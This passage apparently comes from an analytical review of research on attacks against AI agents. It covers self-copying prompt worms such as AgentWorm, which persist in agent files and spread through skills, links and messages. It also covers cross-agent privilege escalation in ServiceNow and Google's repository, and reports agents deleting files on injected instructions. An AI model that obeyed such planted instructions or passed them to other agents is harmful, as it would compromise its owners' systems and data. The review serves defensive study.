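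If they were, the experiment shows that a stranger could use a post to make software on other people's machines contact a server the stranger chose, without exploiting a bug or stealing a password. This is useful to an attacker because whatever is on the server's page then enters the agent's context window, and the attacker can change the page at any time.

But reading a forum and opening its links is close to what the agents' owners had asked them to do. An agent that opens a link might still refuse to run a command or send away a file, or its software might stop it from doing so. Zenity Labs argues, and is right, that the same method could have delivered far more harmful instructions. But the test did not measure whether agents would have carried them out, and Zenity's own laboratory agents were ignoring the crudest attempts.

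The experiment also gives no success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts without following the link. The thousand visitors might be most of the agents that saw the link or a small minority.

### People, scripts and agents

Many of the "agents" in these studies may have been people, or scripts without a language model. A researcher at the security company Tenable used a command-line tool to register a few accounts and pose as a bot, and at first nobody seemed to notice. Owners could also tell a real agent exactly what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate autonomous accounts from human-directed ones. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while one that waits for its owner's orders should post irregularly.

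Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. For two accounts that both average four hours between posts, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give one well above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as under human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as under human influence, and 29.9% fell in between.

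The 15.3% figure probably underestimates the share of autonomous accounts. Moltbook told agents to post when they had something to share, so an agent could wake on schedule and post nothing. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its regular visits, its coefficient is the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts on half its visits therefore has a coefficient of about 0.7 and is classed as ambiguous, even if nobody interfered. But skipping posts at random cannot raise the coefficient above 1, so it does not explain the 54.8%.

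Moltbook's roughly 44-hour shutdown after the database exposure might explain part of it. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of about 1.5, which would count as human influence unless the calculation left out the shutdown.

Li uses the shutdown as the main test of the method. Agents needed new tokens afterwards, and Li expected those with attentive owners to return first. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The difference is in the direction Li predicted, but the long gap could have made returning accounts look irregular whoever ran them. The 36.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% that Li reports for the accounts classified. Two other checks, on the content of posts and on the owners' X accounts, showed no relation to timing. Li concludes that these checks measure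 other kinds of human involvement. That may be true, but it means they don't support the timing method.

Regular timing doesn't prove that an account is autonomous, since a person can schedule a script. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people prompted many of the posts. But the median post received its first comment after 16 seconds, which suggests that software wrote many of the replies. Both can be true of the same account, because a person can prompt its posts while software writes its replies automatically.

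Assessing the security risk does not require settling much of this dispute. 10a Labs argues that a malicious post is dangerous whether an agent or a person wrote it. That is true for the agent reading the post, since a bad skill is no safer to install because a human recommended it. Counts of hostile posts therefore remain useful as rough measures of what agents could encounter. Zenity's experiment is also mostly unaffected, because it depends on who read the posts, and there is no dispute that people wrote the bait.

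The evidence is much weaker for claims about what agents do of their own accord. Li traced six of the most famous Moltbook phenomena to the accounts that started them and found none that began with a clearly autonomous agent. If people wrote the calls for liberation, those posts are little evidence of whether agents would turn on their owners. People may also have written the more encouraging posts, in which agents seemed to recognise attacks and warn each other. The evidence is even weaker for Riegler and Gautam's description of Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts as a possible "dormant botnet", because many of those accounts had no agent behind them.

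### Training later models on Moltbook text

A post that no agent obeys can still affect later agents if a developer collects it to train a language model. This takes longer than influencing agents through a heartbeat, but the post could affect every agent that uses the new model, including those whose owners have never heard of Moltbook.

Brach and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. They then gave it TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the original model on an equal number of samples from Reddit.

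| Amount of extra training | TruthfulQA score after Moltbook | TruthfulQA score after Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Most of the harm to the model seems to come from training on social media posts of any kind, not from anything specific to agents' text, because training on Reddit posts did similar damage. The model trained on Moltbook did slightly worse than the one trained on Reddit at the highest setting and slightly better at the lowest, so there is no consistent difference between them.

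Brach and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, score the answers for alignment (roughly, whether they were free of harmful intentions). The original model scored 93 out of 100. After a medium amount of training, the average score was 80 for the Moltbook model and 75 for the Reddit model, with margins of error of 15 points or more. After the most training, the Moltbook model scored 92.5. These scores are too erratic to show either that agent-written text is more harmful than human text or that it is safe.

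The experiment used one base model and general tests, and did not test for specific instructions that an attacker might plant in the posts for a later model to learn. Brach and colleagues recommend that developers screen the posts for leaked credentials before training on them. They also recommend checking the links, because agents linked to Moltbook far more often than to any other site, and a program that gathers training text by following links could collect more Moltbook text.

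## AgentWorm: an experiment with instructions that copy themselves between agents

The hostile posts on Moltbook could affect only the agents that read them, but an instruction can reach many more agents if it also gets each reader to pass it on. Zhang, Wei and colleagues built an attack of this kind, AgentWorm, and tested it in 2026 on OpenClaw agents in an isolated laboratory network. It completed all its stages in 63% of trials. AgentWorm relies on things that agents ordinarily do, such as reading messages, editing their own files and writing to each other, rather than on a bug in OpenClaw.

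### Self-copying prompts in 2024

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988, showed that plain text could spread in a similar way between AI email assistants. These assistants stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when they drafted a reply. A Morris II message contained text meant to override the model's rules, an instruction to reproduce the message, and a harmful task. If an assistant retrieved the message while drafting a reply, the reply could carry the message and private details to the recipient's assistant.

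*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers tested Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The attack required no clicks, but it depended on assistants that stored and retrieved messages automatically.

*Agent Smith* (2024) used an image instead of text. It simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. Placing one specially altered image in one agent's memory made almost all of them misbehave, and the number of infected agents grew exponentially. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated text prompts that copied themselves between agents within one system, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

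"AI worm" can also mean a program that uses its own language model to find weaknesses in other computers and break into them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that spread to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days in a contained network. AgentWorm doesn't break into computers or have its own model, so it works only if the agents that read it follow its instructions.

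### Three stages and three routes

In the first stage, persistence, an agent reads the instruction and adds it to AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. In the second stage, execution, the agent starts its next session, finds the attacker's task, or payload, among its standing instructions, and carries it out. In the third stage, propagation, the agent adds the instruction to its messages in shared chats, where other agents read it.

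Suppose the members of a cycling club each have an agent in the same group chat, and a stranger wants all the agents to create an empty file called "puncture". The first agent reads the stranger's message on Monday and saves the request in AGENTS.md. On Tuesday it starts a new session and creates the file. Later that day someone asks it about a route, and it includes the stranger's request in its answer. A second agent reads the answer and saves the request too, although the stranger has sent only one message.

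AgentWorm can travel by three routes. An infected agent can send a link to a web page that contains the instruction, recommend a skill that contains it, or write the whole instruction into a message. Zhang, Wei and colleagues combined each route with three payloads. One gathered basic information about the computer, one used up its resources, and one fetched further orders from a server, where the attacker could change them at any time.

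### How the researchers tested it

The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw, version 2026.3.12, on one machine without modifying the software or the models. Each copy had its own files and could communicate with the others only through a relay that imitated a chat service.

The researchers paired each of three routes with each of three payloads, which gave nine conditions. They ran 50 trials of each condition with each of five models, or 2,250 trials in all, and reset everything between trials. They infected the first agent themselves, after which the agents acted without human help. The infected agent could try up to three times to persuade its target, with up to eight turns of conversation in each attempt.

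To check for persistence, the researchers searched the target's AGENTS.md for words from the payload. They then restarted the agent and looked for files that the payload would leave behind. Finally, they asked the agent a routine question in a new chat and checked whether its answer included the instruction. They counted a trial as a success only if all three checks were positive.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
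|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The skill route worked best against every model except MiniMax-M2.5. GLM-5 resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted nearly all the skills, which suggests that a model can reject strangers' messages and still accept anything that arrives as a skill. But the 82% average may be too high for real conditions. The researchers list pre-installed skill packages among the parts they scripted, so their agents may never have had the chance to refuse an unfamiliar skill.

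Zhang, Wei and colleagues also claim that success did not depend on the payload. The average success rates are fairly close, at 69% for gathering information, 62% for using up resources and 57% for fetching orders. But GLM-5's rates on the direct-message route were 62%, 38% and 16% respectively, so the payload mattered considerably for at least one model.

Repeated attempts helped the worm. Kimi-K2.5's overall rate was 22% after one attempt and 40% after up to three. The researchers conclude that persistence wears down a model's defences. Yet three independent attempts with a 22% chance each would succeed about 53% of the time, so the later attempts seem to have worked less well than the first. (The comparison is rough, because the infected agent tried again only if its target had not saved the instruction.)

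### What happens over several hops

A successful trial showed only that an agent would send out the instruction, so the researchers also ran 90 chains, 30 for each route, to test whether the next agent would obey it. In each chain, they counted how many agents in a row the worm infected, up to a limit of five.

| Route | Average chain length | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
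| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

On the first two routes, an agent passes on only a link or the name of a skill, so the tenth agent would read the same file as the first. On the direct-message route, each agent has to write out the instruction, and models tend to reword what they repeat. In the experiment, the instruction gradually sounded less authoritative, until an order from a coordinator read like a suggestion from a colleague. The directions for changing the file also became vaguer.

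Judging by the figures, this mattered a great deal. The 30 direct-message chains averaged three successful hops each, or about 90 in total. If 74% of all attempted hops succeeded, about 30 failed, or one per chain, so nearly every chain must have broken before the fifth hop. If the chance of success had been 74% at every hop, about seven of the 30 chains would have reached the fifth hop.

Other experiments show that an attacker may get around this weakness. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used language models to search for instructions that kept their effect after being summarised and paraphrased. These survived better than ordinary instructions, although Zha and Wang give no figures. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and instructions that spread between agents. According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться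 между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian news report on that study, the researchers passed four harmful instructions along chains of 20 agents. At each step they deleted every file except SOUL.md, the persona file, where the agent could save a copy of the instruction. All four instructions reached the end of the chain, and some changed along the way and became better at infecting new agents.

The chain results may also depend on the model. AgentWorm used MiniMax-M2.5 by default and names no other model for the chains. If the chains ran on MiniMax-M2.5, the averages come from the model that complied most often, and chains of Kimi-K2.5 agents would probably have been shorter.

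### Agents that spread the worm without running it

AgentWorm puts two separate entries in AGENTS.md. One tells the agent to carry out the payload when a session starts, and the other tells it to include the instruction in its messages. An agent that refuses the first entry, or lacks the tools for it, may still follow the second.

This happened most often with Kimi-K2.5, which passed on the instruction in 55% of trials but completed all three stages in only 40%. In the 15% of trials where it passed on the instruction without completing all three, it had presumably saved the instruction and refused the payload, since it often blocked suspicious commands after a restart. The researchers call such agents asymptomatic carriers. Their owners would have little reason to investigate, because nothing has gone wrong on their own computers.

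In all 90 further trials, the instruction was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts. The agents carried out the payload after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

### The epidemic model

Zhang, Wei and colleagues then estimated how far the worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They used a standard epidemic model in which infected agents recover but can be reinfected. An agent recovers when, for example, its owner resets its files.

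The model has three inputs. Each infected agent contacts k others per cycle of interaction, each contact succeeds with probability s, and owners clear a share γ of the infections per cycle. Early in an outbreak, every infected agent produces k × s new ones per cycle, so infection alone would multiply the total by 1 + k × s. Clearing multiplies it by 1 − γ. Logarithms turn these multipliers into continuous rates:

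- infection rate: βc = ln(1 + k × s)
- clearing rate: γc = −ln(1 − γ)

As the worm spreads, more of its contacts reach agents that already have it, so the infection rate falls to βc times the share of agents that are still healthy. The outbreak levels off when this rate equals γc. The healthy share is then γc/βc, so the infected share is 1 − γc/βc.

For Kimi-K2.5, s is 0.40. The researchers assumed five contacts per cycle, which makes βc = ln(3), or about 1.099. If owners clear 5% of infections per cycle, γc is about 0.051 and the infected share is about 95%. If they clear 50%, γc is about 0.693 and the share is about 37%.

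The 95% figure for the most resistant model in the study comes mostly from the assumed clearing rate. At 5% per cycle, an agent stays infected for about 20 cycles on average, which gives it a hundred contacts. Under the same assumptions, a worm that succeeded 4% of the time would still infect about 72% of the agents. The researchers measured the success rate s, but chose the contact rate k and the clearing rate γ. A cycle also has no fixed length in hours or days.

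Their choice of s also understates the spread in one respect, because it requires all three stages, and a carrier can spread the worm without running the payload. If s is instead Kimi-K2.5's 55% rate of passing on the instruction, the infected share at 50% clearing rises from 37% to 48%.

#### Who talks to whom

The model assumes uniform mixing, meaning any agent is equally likely to contact any other. *Agent Smith* similarly pairs its agents at random. Real agents, however, mostly talk to the same few others.

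Suppose the 40,000 agents belong to closed group chats of six. Each agent still has five contacts, so k is unchanged, and s and γ can stay the same. But a worm that starts in one chat can infect at most six agents, or 0.015% of the total. If a few agents belong to two chats, the outcome depends largely on whether the worm spreads through them into other chats.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that this kind of bottleneck can hinder a prompt's spread. They had teams of six agents work on a coding project, with one agent infected from the start. In some runs, the infected agent could message all the others. In the rest, it could message only one, which could then message the others. Prompts that spread well in the first arrangement did poorly in the second, mainly because they failed at the second hop. Some still got through.

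Uneven contact can also help a worm. On a forum like Moltbook, where a few accounts write much of the content, infecting one of those accounts would expose far more readers than the model's five contacts per cycle. The projection is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit for a real outbreak, but it does show that even a mediocre worm can spread widely if clean-up is slow and infected agents keep meeting new ones.

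### Written rules, command restrictions and the sandbox

The researchers tested several defences on four of the five models, leaving out Nemotron-3-Super. They first tried written rules like those OpenClaw users already put in their agents' files. Without such rules, the attack's overall success rate on the four models was 65%. General advice to be careful reduced it to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data instead of instructions reduced it to 53%, and the strictest set, which also told agents never to change their own files at an outsider's request, reduced it to 37%.

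After an infection, AGENTS.md contained both the owner's strictest rules and the attacker's instruction, and the model had to choose between them. In the cases the researchers inspected, it tended to treat the two as equally authoritative and follow the one with more specific steps.

A written warning worked much better in *Mind Viruses*, where adding one paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt almost completely stopped the spread. The researchers then spent 15 rounds trying to get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. Xakep reports that they tried more than 150 variants and that none infected more than one agent in the chain. The warning may have worked because it described the threat directly, or because Claude Haiku 4.5 was better at obeying warnings than the models in the AgentWorm study. The two experiments used different models, warnings and attacks, so they don't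 show which explanation is right.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also tested two controls that come with OpenClaw and operate outside the model. One restricts or blocks commands on the owner's computer. The other is the sandbox, which in their test ran the agent's tools in a temporary container and discarded any changed files when the session ended.

| Setting | Saved the instruction | Carried out the payload | Passed on the instruction |
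|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped every payload but barely slowed the worm's spread, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool that the restriction did not cover. Infected agents still passed the worm on without running its payload, so an owner who saw only that the payload had failed might think the problem was solved.

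The sandbox stopped all three stages, and the researchers call it the decisive control. This is convincing for a worm that depends on AGENTS.md, but less so for self-copying instructions in general. They tested propagation in a new chat after a restart, when the sandbox had discarded the altered file. An agent might still have passed on the instruction during the session when it first read it. Zha and Wang found that their own worm could still spread when they blocked file writing but left messaging on. To stop both persistence and propagation, they had to block file writing and messaging together, which also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

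#### How many owners turn these controls on

On 27 April 2026, the researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for OpenClaw configuration files. They found 104, and 82 valid files remained after they removed duplicates. The collection included 36 backups of users' own settings and 14 active deployments. None of these 50 files restricted commands or turned on the sandbox, though 29 of the 36 backups required authentication at OpenClaw's Gateway. Authentication keeps strangers from logging in, but AgentWorm arrives in messages the agent already has permission to read.

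These files are a small and unusual sample, since most people do not publish their settings. Even in a random sample, finding none among 36 backups would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the sandbox is off by default and the extra controls take effort. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, then chose a less strict setting.

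### Trying the worm on Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a separate program with a design similar to OpenClaw's. It loads the same kinds of workspace files and can install skills from ClawHub. The researchers tested a version of AgentWorm on it using MiniMax-M2.5 and the skill route, with 20 trials for each of three payloads. The attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw.

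Two features of Hermes made the attack harder. First, a scanner checks skills on installation. It blocked all the original payloads, so the researchers had to rewrite them. But it never caught the instructions to spread the skill, because they were in ordinary language and the scanner looks for suspicious commands. Second, Hermes opens a skill's full instructions only when a task calls for them, so an infected agent might not reach the payload for some time.

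The experiment shows that the attack does not depend on a peculiarity of OpenClaw. It provides less evidence about the other two routes, because the researchers left out web pages, since Hermes refuses to open local and private network addresses, and did not test direct messages. With one payload, agents passed on the instruction in 75% of trials but saved it in only 70%. At least one agent therefore spread the instruction without storing it, which is a reason not to rely on file protection alone.

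### Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested AgentWorm on five models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also used fixed message templates and quiet channels. In a busy chat, other messages could distract an agent from the instruction, and a person might notice an odd request to edit a file. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly and fail more often than theirs did.

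Zha and Wang reproduced the general result on three agent programs, which they do not name because the developers were still working on repairs. One hostile message led to chains of three infected agents, including a chain that crossed from one program to another. The worm succeeded every time with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these were small, older models, and Zha and Wang do not report the number of trials. Files that OpenClaw-style programs load during scheduled heartbeats spread the worm more effectively than persona or policy files. Zha and Wang think this is because the text enters as part of a user's request, which models treat as a direct order. If they are right, protecting AGENTS.md would still leave the heartbeat files exposed, and those are a better target.

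*Mind Viruses*, by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers more recent models. In the coding project, a prompt advocating AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea, which is a stricter test than searching the file for words from the payload.

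A model that resisted in one setting did not necessarily resist in another. Xakep reports that GPT-5.4 was as vulnerable as Claude Haiku 4.5 in a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw. In one run, Haiku 4.5 deleted a folder of credentials and code projects after an instruction led it to believe that a previous user had left a mess on a shared machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to. None of AgentWorm's infected agents had done anything similar in five restarts, so how long an infection lasts may depend heavily on the model.

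OpenAI found self-copying prompts with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models by sending prompts, observing the results and trying again. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI made the discovery in June 2026 and published it on 25 September. The affected models were research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in a test on the chat service Slack, GPT-5.5. In one case, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. The tool calls were simulated, and the published examples show one agent copying the instruction, with no second agent to receive it. OpenAI has since added self-copying to the attacks that GPT-Red practises, so that later models can learn to resist them.

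### Self-copying prompts in real products

Two demonstrations have come closer to ordinary use. AgentHopper, described in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories, which stored the instruction and carried it to the next assistant. The other targeted Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document so that Copilot would see them but a reader would not. When someone used the document as a source for a new one, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file.

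Måløy's worm spreads only when a person reuses an infected document, so it would probably be slower than one triggered by a heartbeat. But people keep documents for years and use them as templates, so a copy could start spreading again long after people had forgotten the original. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a fix, but withheld the text of the instructions.

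None of these reports describes an outbreak among people's own agents or documents. Morris II, AgentWorm and the later experiments all ran under researchers' control, and OpenAI observed no effects outside its simulations. But an outbreak among agents that only pass the instructions on would be hard to notice, because each infected agent would keep doing its work and the only symptom would be extra text in its messages.

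## Requests passed from a low-privilege agent to a high-privilege one

AgentWorm spread among agents with much the same powers. An attacker can gain more from a single handoff if the second agent can do things that the first cannot. Many organisations let one agent read text from outsiders and keep the dangerous tools for another that only staff can reach. That separation fails if the first agent can ask the second for help. Researchers have shown such failures in ServiceNow's business software and in one of Google's public code repositories. Press reports from October 2026 describe similar failures in systems linked to several other organisations.

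### A support ticket in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software in which companies keep support tickets and other records, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents that work on them. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that attackers could use these agents to copy confidential data, change records and gain extra privileges. Aaron Costello did the research while at AppOmni, a security company that sells a tool for monitoring such agents.

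Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel open only to an administrator. One read and summarised incident tickets. The other could read, create and update tickets and related records. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading the ticket to copy the text of a confidential ticket into it, and to find another agent if it could not do this alone.

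When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, that agent got the second agent to help. The confidential text appeared in the user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user an administrator's role and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all the tests. AppOmni gives no success rates, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how reliably.

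Now Assist agents can call on each other only if three conditions hold, and the default settings met all three. The language model must support agent discovery, which both available models did. The agents must be in the same team, and the software automatically groups agents deployed to the same chat channel. They must also be marked as discoverable, which happens automatically on publication. An administrator who publishes two agents to the same channel therefore connects them, perhaps without realising it.

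Both agents had the administrator's permissions, because a Now Assist agent normally acts with the permissions of whoever started the interaction. ServiceNow's access rules worked in a narrow sense, since they kept the ordinary user out of the confidential ticket and let the administrator in. But the two agents had different tools, and the first could get around its own limits by asking the second to use its tools. The tool-less reader agent that OpenClaw's developers recommend could get around its limits in the same way if other agents accept requests from it.

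ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello also described it as expected behaviour under certain default options, and told The Hacker News that this made it worrying. Each customer therefore has to fix the problem themselves. AppOmni advises customers to put agents in small teams, each with a single job, and to have a person approve every action by a powerful tool.

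Splitting up the teams seems safer than requiring approval, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Approval would probably have stopped an agent from handing out an administrator's role, which looks alarming in any context. But it might not have stopped the copied ticket, because an administrator who has just asked for help with a ticket could easily approve an update to it without reading the new text.

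### A triage agent with a collaborator's account

Google's Agent Development Kit is software for building agents, and Google keeps the Python version in a public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem there (an "issue") or propose a change to the code (a "pull request"), and the maintainers decide which changes to merge. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, showed how an outsider's pull request could trigger an agent meant only for the maintainers.

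A triage agent read each new pull request. It had three tools, which let it look up the request, label it and comment on it. A separate review agent, built on Google's Gemini, started when someone with a trusted role in the repository posted a comment that began with the agent's name. It took the rest of the comment as its instructions.

The triage agent posted its comments through adk-bot, an ordinary user account, not one of GitHub's special accounts for software. The account had the trusted status of collaborator, so if a stranger could get the triage agent to begin a comment with the review agent's name, GitHub would correctly report that a collaborator had called the review agent.

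Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the repository. The triage agent ignored his first attempts, apparently because it was instructed to apply the project's contributor guidelines. He then wrote a plausible pull request that followed the guidelines and presented the call to the review agent as a routine step. The triage agent posted the comment, which started the review agent. Other people had already got the real triage agent to post text they chose, so it was also open to injection, but the handoff to the review agent ran only in the replica.

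The review agent could not add code to the repository, but its access token allowed it to edit other people's comments, submit reviews and change labels. Nobody had restricted the commands the agent could run, so an injected instruction could also make it take the token and use it for actions its normal tools did not offer.

Lisichkin worked out how an attacker might use this. The attacker would first earn a reputation with honest contributions, then submit a pull request with malicious code hidden in it. A second pull request would carry the injected instructions, which would forge a history for the first. A maintainer would seem to have commented asking for an automated check, and the bot would seem to have run the check and approved the change, so the next maintainer to look at it would think it was ready to merge.

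#### Why Google paid nothing

Lisichkin reported the flaw on 2 June 2026. On 9 July the panel that runs Google's reward programme for open-source software declined to pay him. The panel said that a maintainer still has to merge a change after a bot reviews it, and that the programme does not reward attacks that need social engineering to compromise the supply chain. Google did make the repository more secure and credited him on its honourable mentions page.

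Lisichkin accepts much of this. He writes that human review and Google's other safeguards kept the flaws from compromising the repository. But he argues that each part of the system was defensible when examined alone and that the weakness was in one agent's ability to start another, so a security review that examines the agents one at a time will miss it.

The panel's reason is fair for deciding a payment, but it is little help in judging how much protection the maintainer provides. The attack targets the evidence the maintainer relies on. A forged approval hardly matters if maintainers read every line of a change, but if they read less closely when a colleague and a bot both seem satisfied, the last check is weaker than it looks, most of all on the changes the attacker has prepared.

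Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. Whether that is right depends on what counts as production, because Costello had shown a similar handoff in a commercial product nine months earlier, and Lisichkin's handoff took place in a replica.

#### A second pair of agents

Soon after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added more agents to the repository. An analysis agent read issues that outsiders opened and commented on some of them, again as adk-bot. A repair agent wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account posted the right command. Because adk-bot counted as a trusted account, an outsider could trigger the repair agent by writing an issue that led the analysis agent to post the command. Lisichkin reported this on 5 June, three days after his first report.

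An attacker could steal much more from the repair agent, because its machine held adk-bot's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key. The agent's software let it run only two programs, but one of those can start others, and the restriction did not cover files the agent wrote. Lisichkin sent Google a video in which text in an issue led to the theft of the token. He could not tell from public information whether the token would have let a thief change the main code directly.

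Google again judged the impact to be limited, because code is imported and reviewed internally before it reaches the company's own codebase. This answer is less convincing than the first, because a thief can use a stolen key without merging any code. Google confirmed that the key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, though in a project used only for managing GitHub.

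Google had removed the affected automation by 2 July, but adk-bot's token still had broad permissions. Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. When Lisichkin published on 3 August, Google had not yet decided whether to pay for the second report.

### Protocol pivoting

The October reports concern Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, he demonstrated attacks on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. Infobae reports that he did the work within the previous five months. Many of the flaws involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources.

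Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. An agent reads a hostile instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task. The next agent or tool trusts the sender because both belong to the same organisation, so it carries out a request it might have refused from an outsider. The attacker enters through one system's communication protocol and exploits the trust built into another's.

The best-documented case is MCP Toolbox for Databases, a Google program that gives agents access to databases and other services. The Toolbox could send web requests for an agent, and it checked some of what the agent supplied. But websites can redirect a request to a different address, and the Toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker who influenced the request could therefore make the Toolbox contact a service that the attacker could not reach directly, inside the network of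 the company running the Toolbox. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

The press reports give the flaw a severity score of 8 out of 10, which matches the score in OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026). This entry in a public database of software flaws is dated 31 July and covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of the Toolbox. Its scoring indicates that an attacker needs no account and no action by a user, and that nobody had reported an exploit. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14540*, the corresponding entry in the main international catalogue, adds that an attacker or a "malicious data-driven prompt" could trigger the flaw. Google fixed it by limiting the addresses that the Toolbox may contact.

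The flaw at Rapid7 scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September. Neither press report explains what the attacks on JPMorgan Chase or the two governments achieved, so the list of well-known targets is weaker evidence than the two scores. But the scores rate a fault in one program, regardless of what sends the bad request, and do not measure how easily an instruction passes from agent to agent.

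Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins, since it needs an agent to treat something it has read as an instruction. The Toolbox case suggests that the rest isn't new either, because web developers had to deal with request forgery long before language models, and Google's fix would work just as well against a person who typed in the bad address. But the term "prompt injection" tends to direct attention to the model that was fooled first, whereas Google fixed a program further along, and that fix would work even if every agent before it obeyed the attacker. Protocol pivoting isn't a new kind of fault, but a separate name may be useful if it gets people to test those later programs.

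### Experiments on obedience to other agents

Mohiuddin's account assumes that an agent will carry out requests from an agent it works with that it would refuse from an unfamiliar source. Two 2025 studies tested versions of this assumption on models that are now old.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci and colleagues gave language models access to a command line and tried to get them to install malware. They put the request in the user's prompt, hid it in a document the model would retrieve, or had another agent make it. In the first version of the paper, 7 of 17 models complied with the prompt, 9 with the document and 14 with the other agent, so at least seven models that refused the request from a user accepted it from an agent.

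A revised version of the paper weakens this comparison. It covers 18 models, of which 17 complied with the prompt, 15 with the document and all 18 with the other agent. The models look less safe than before, but only one can have refused a user and then obeyed another agent. The revised figures are therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 obeyed other agents, but poor evidence that they trusted agents more than people.

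Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov studied teams of agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. In a typical team, one agent reads files or web pages, another runs code, and an orchestrator decides which agent acts next. The researchers planted hostile text where the reading agent would find it. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, web-based attacks got the team to run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some attacks worked even when the individual agents refused to do harmful things.

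That last result shows how a team of agents can be less safe than its members. The reading agent can pass on hostile text without obeying it, just by reporting what it found, which is its job. The orchestrator then mistakes the text in this report for the next step of the task and sends it to the agent that runs code. No agent sees both the original page and the resulting command.

Neither study shows how the models of 2026 behave. *Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, a poster by Yildirim and Kultekin at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, addresses the closely related question of whether an instruction can cross from one agent to another. In their set-up, one agent reads a poisoned tool description and writes text into a shared channel. A second agent later reads the channel as part of its normal work and may act on the text with its own permissions. This set-up does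 not test whether the second agent would have refused the same request from a user.

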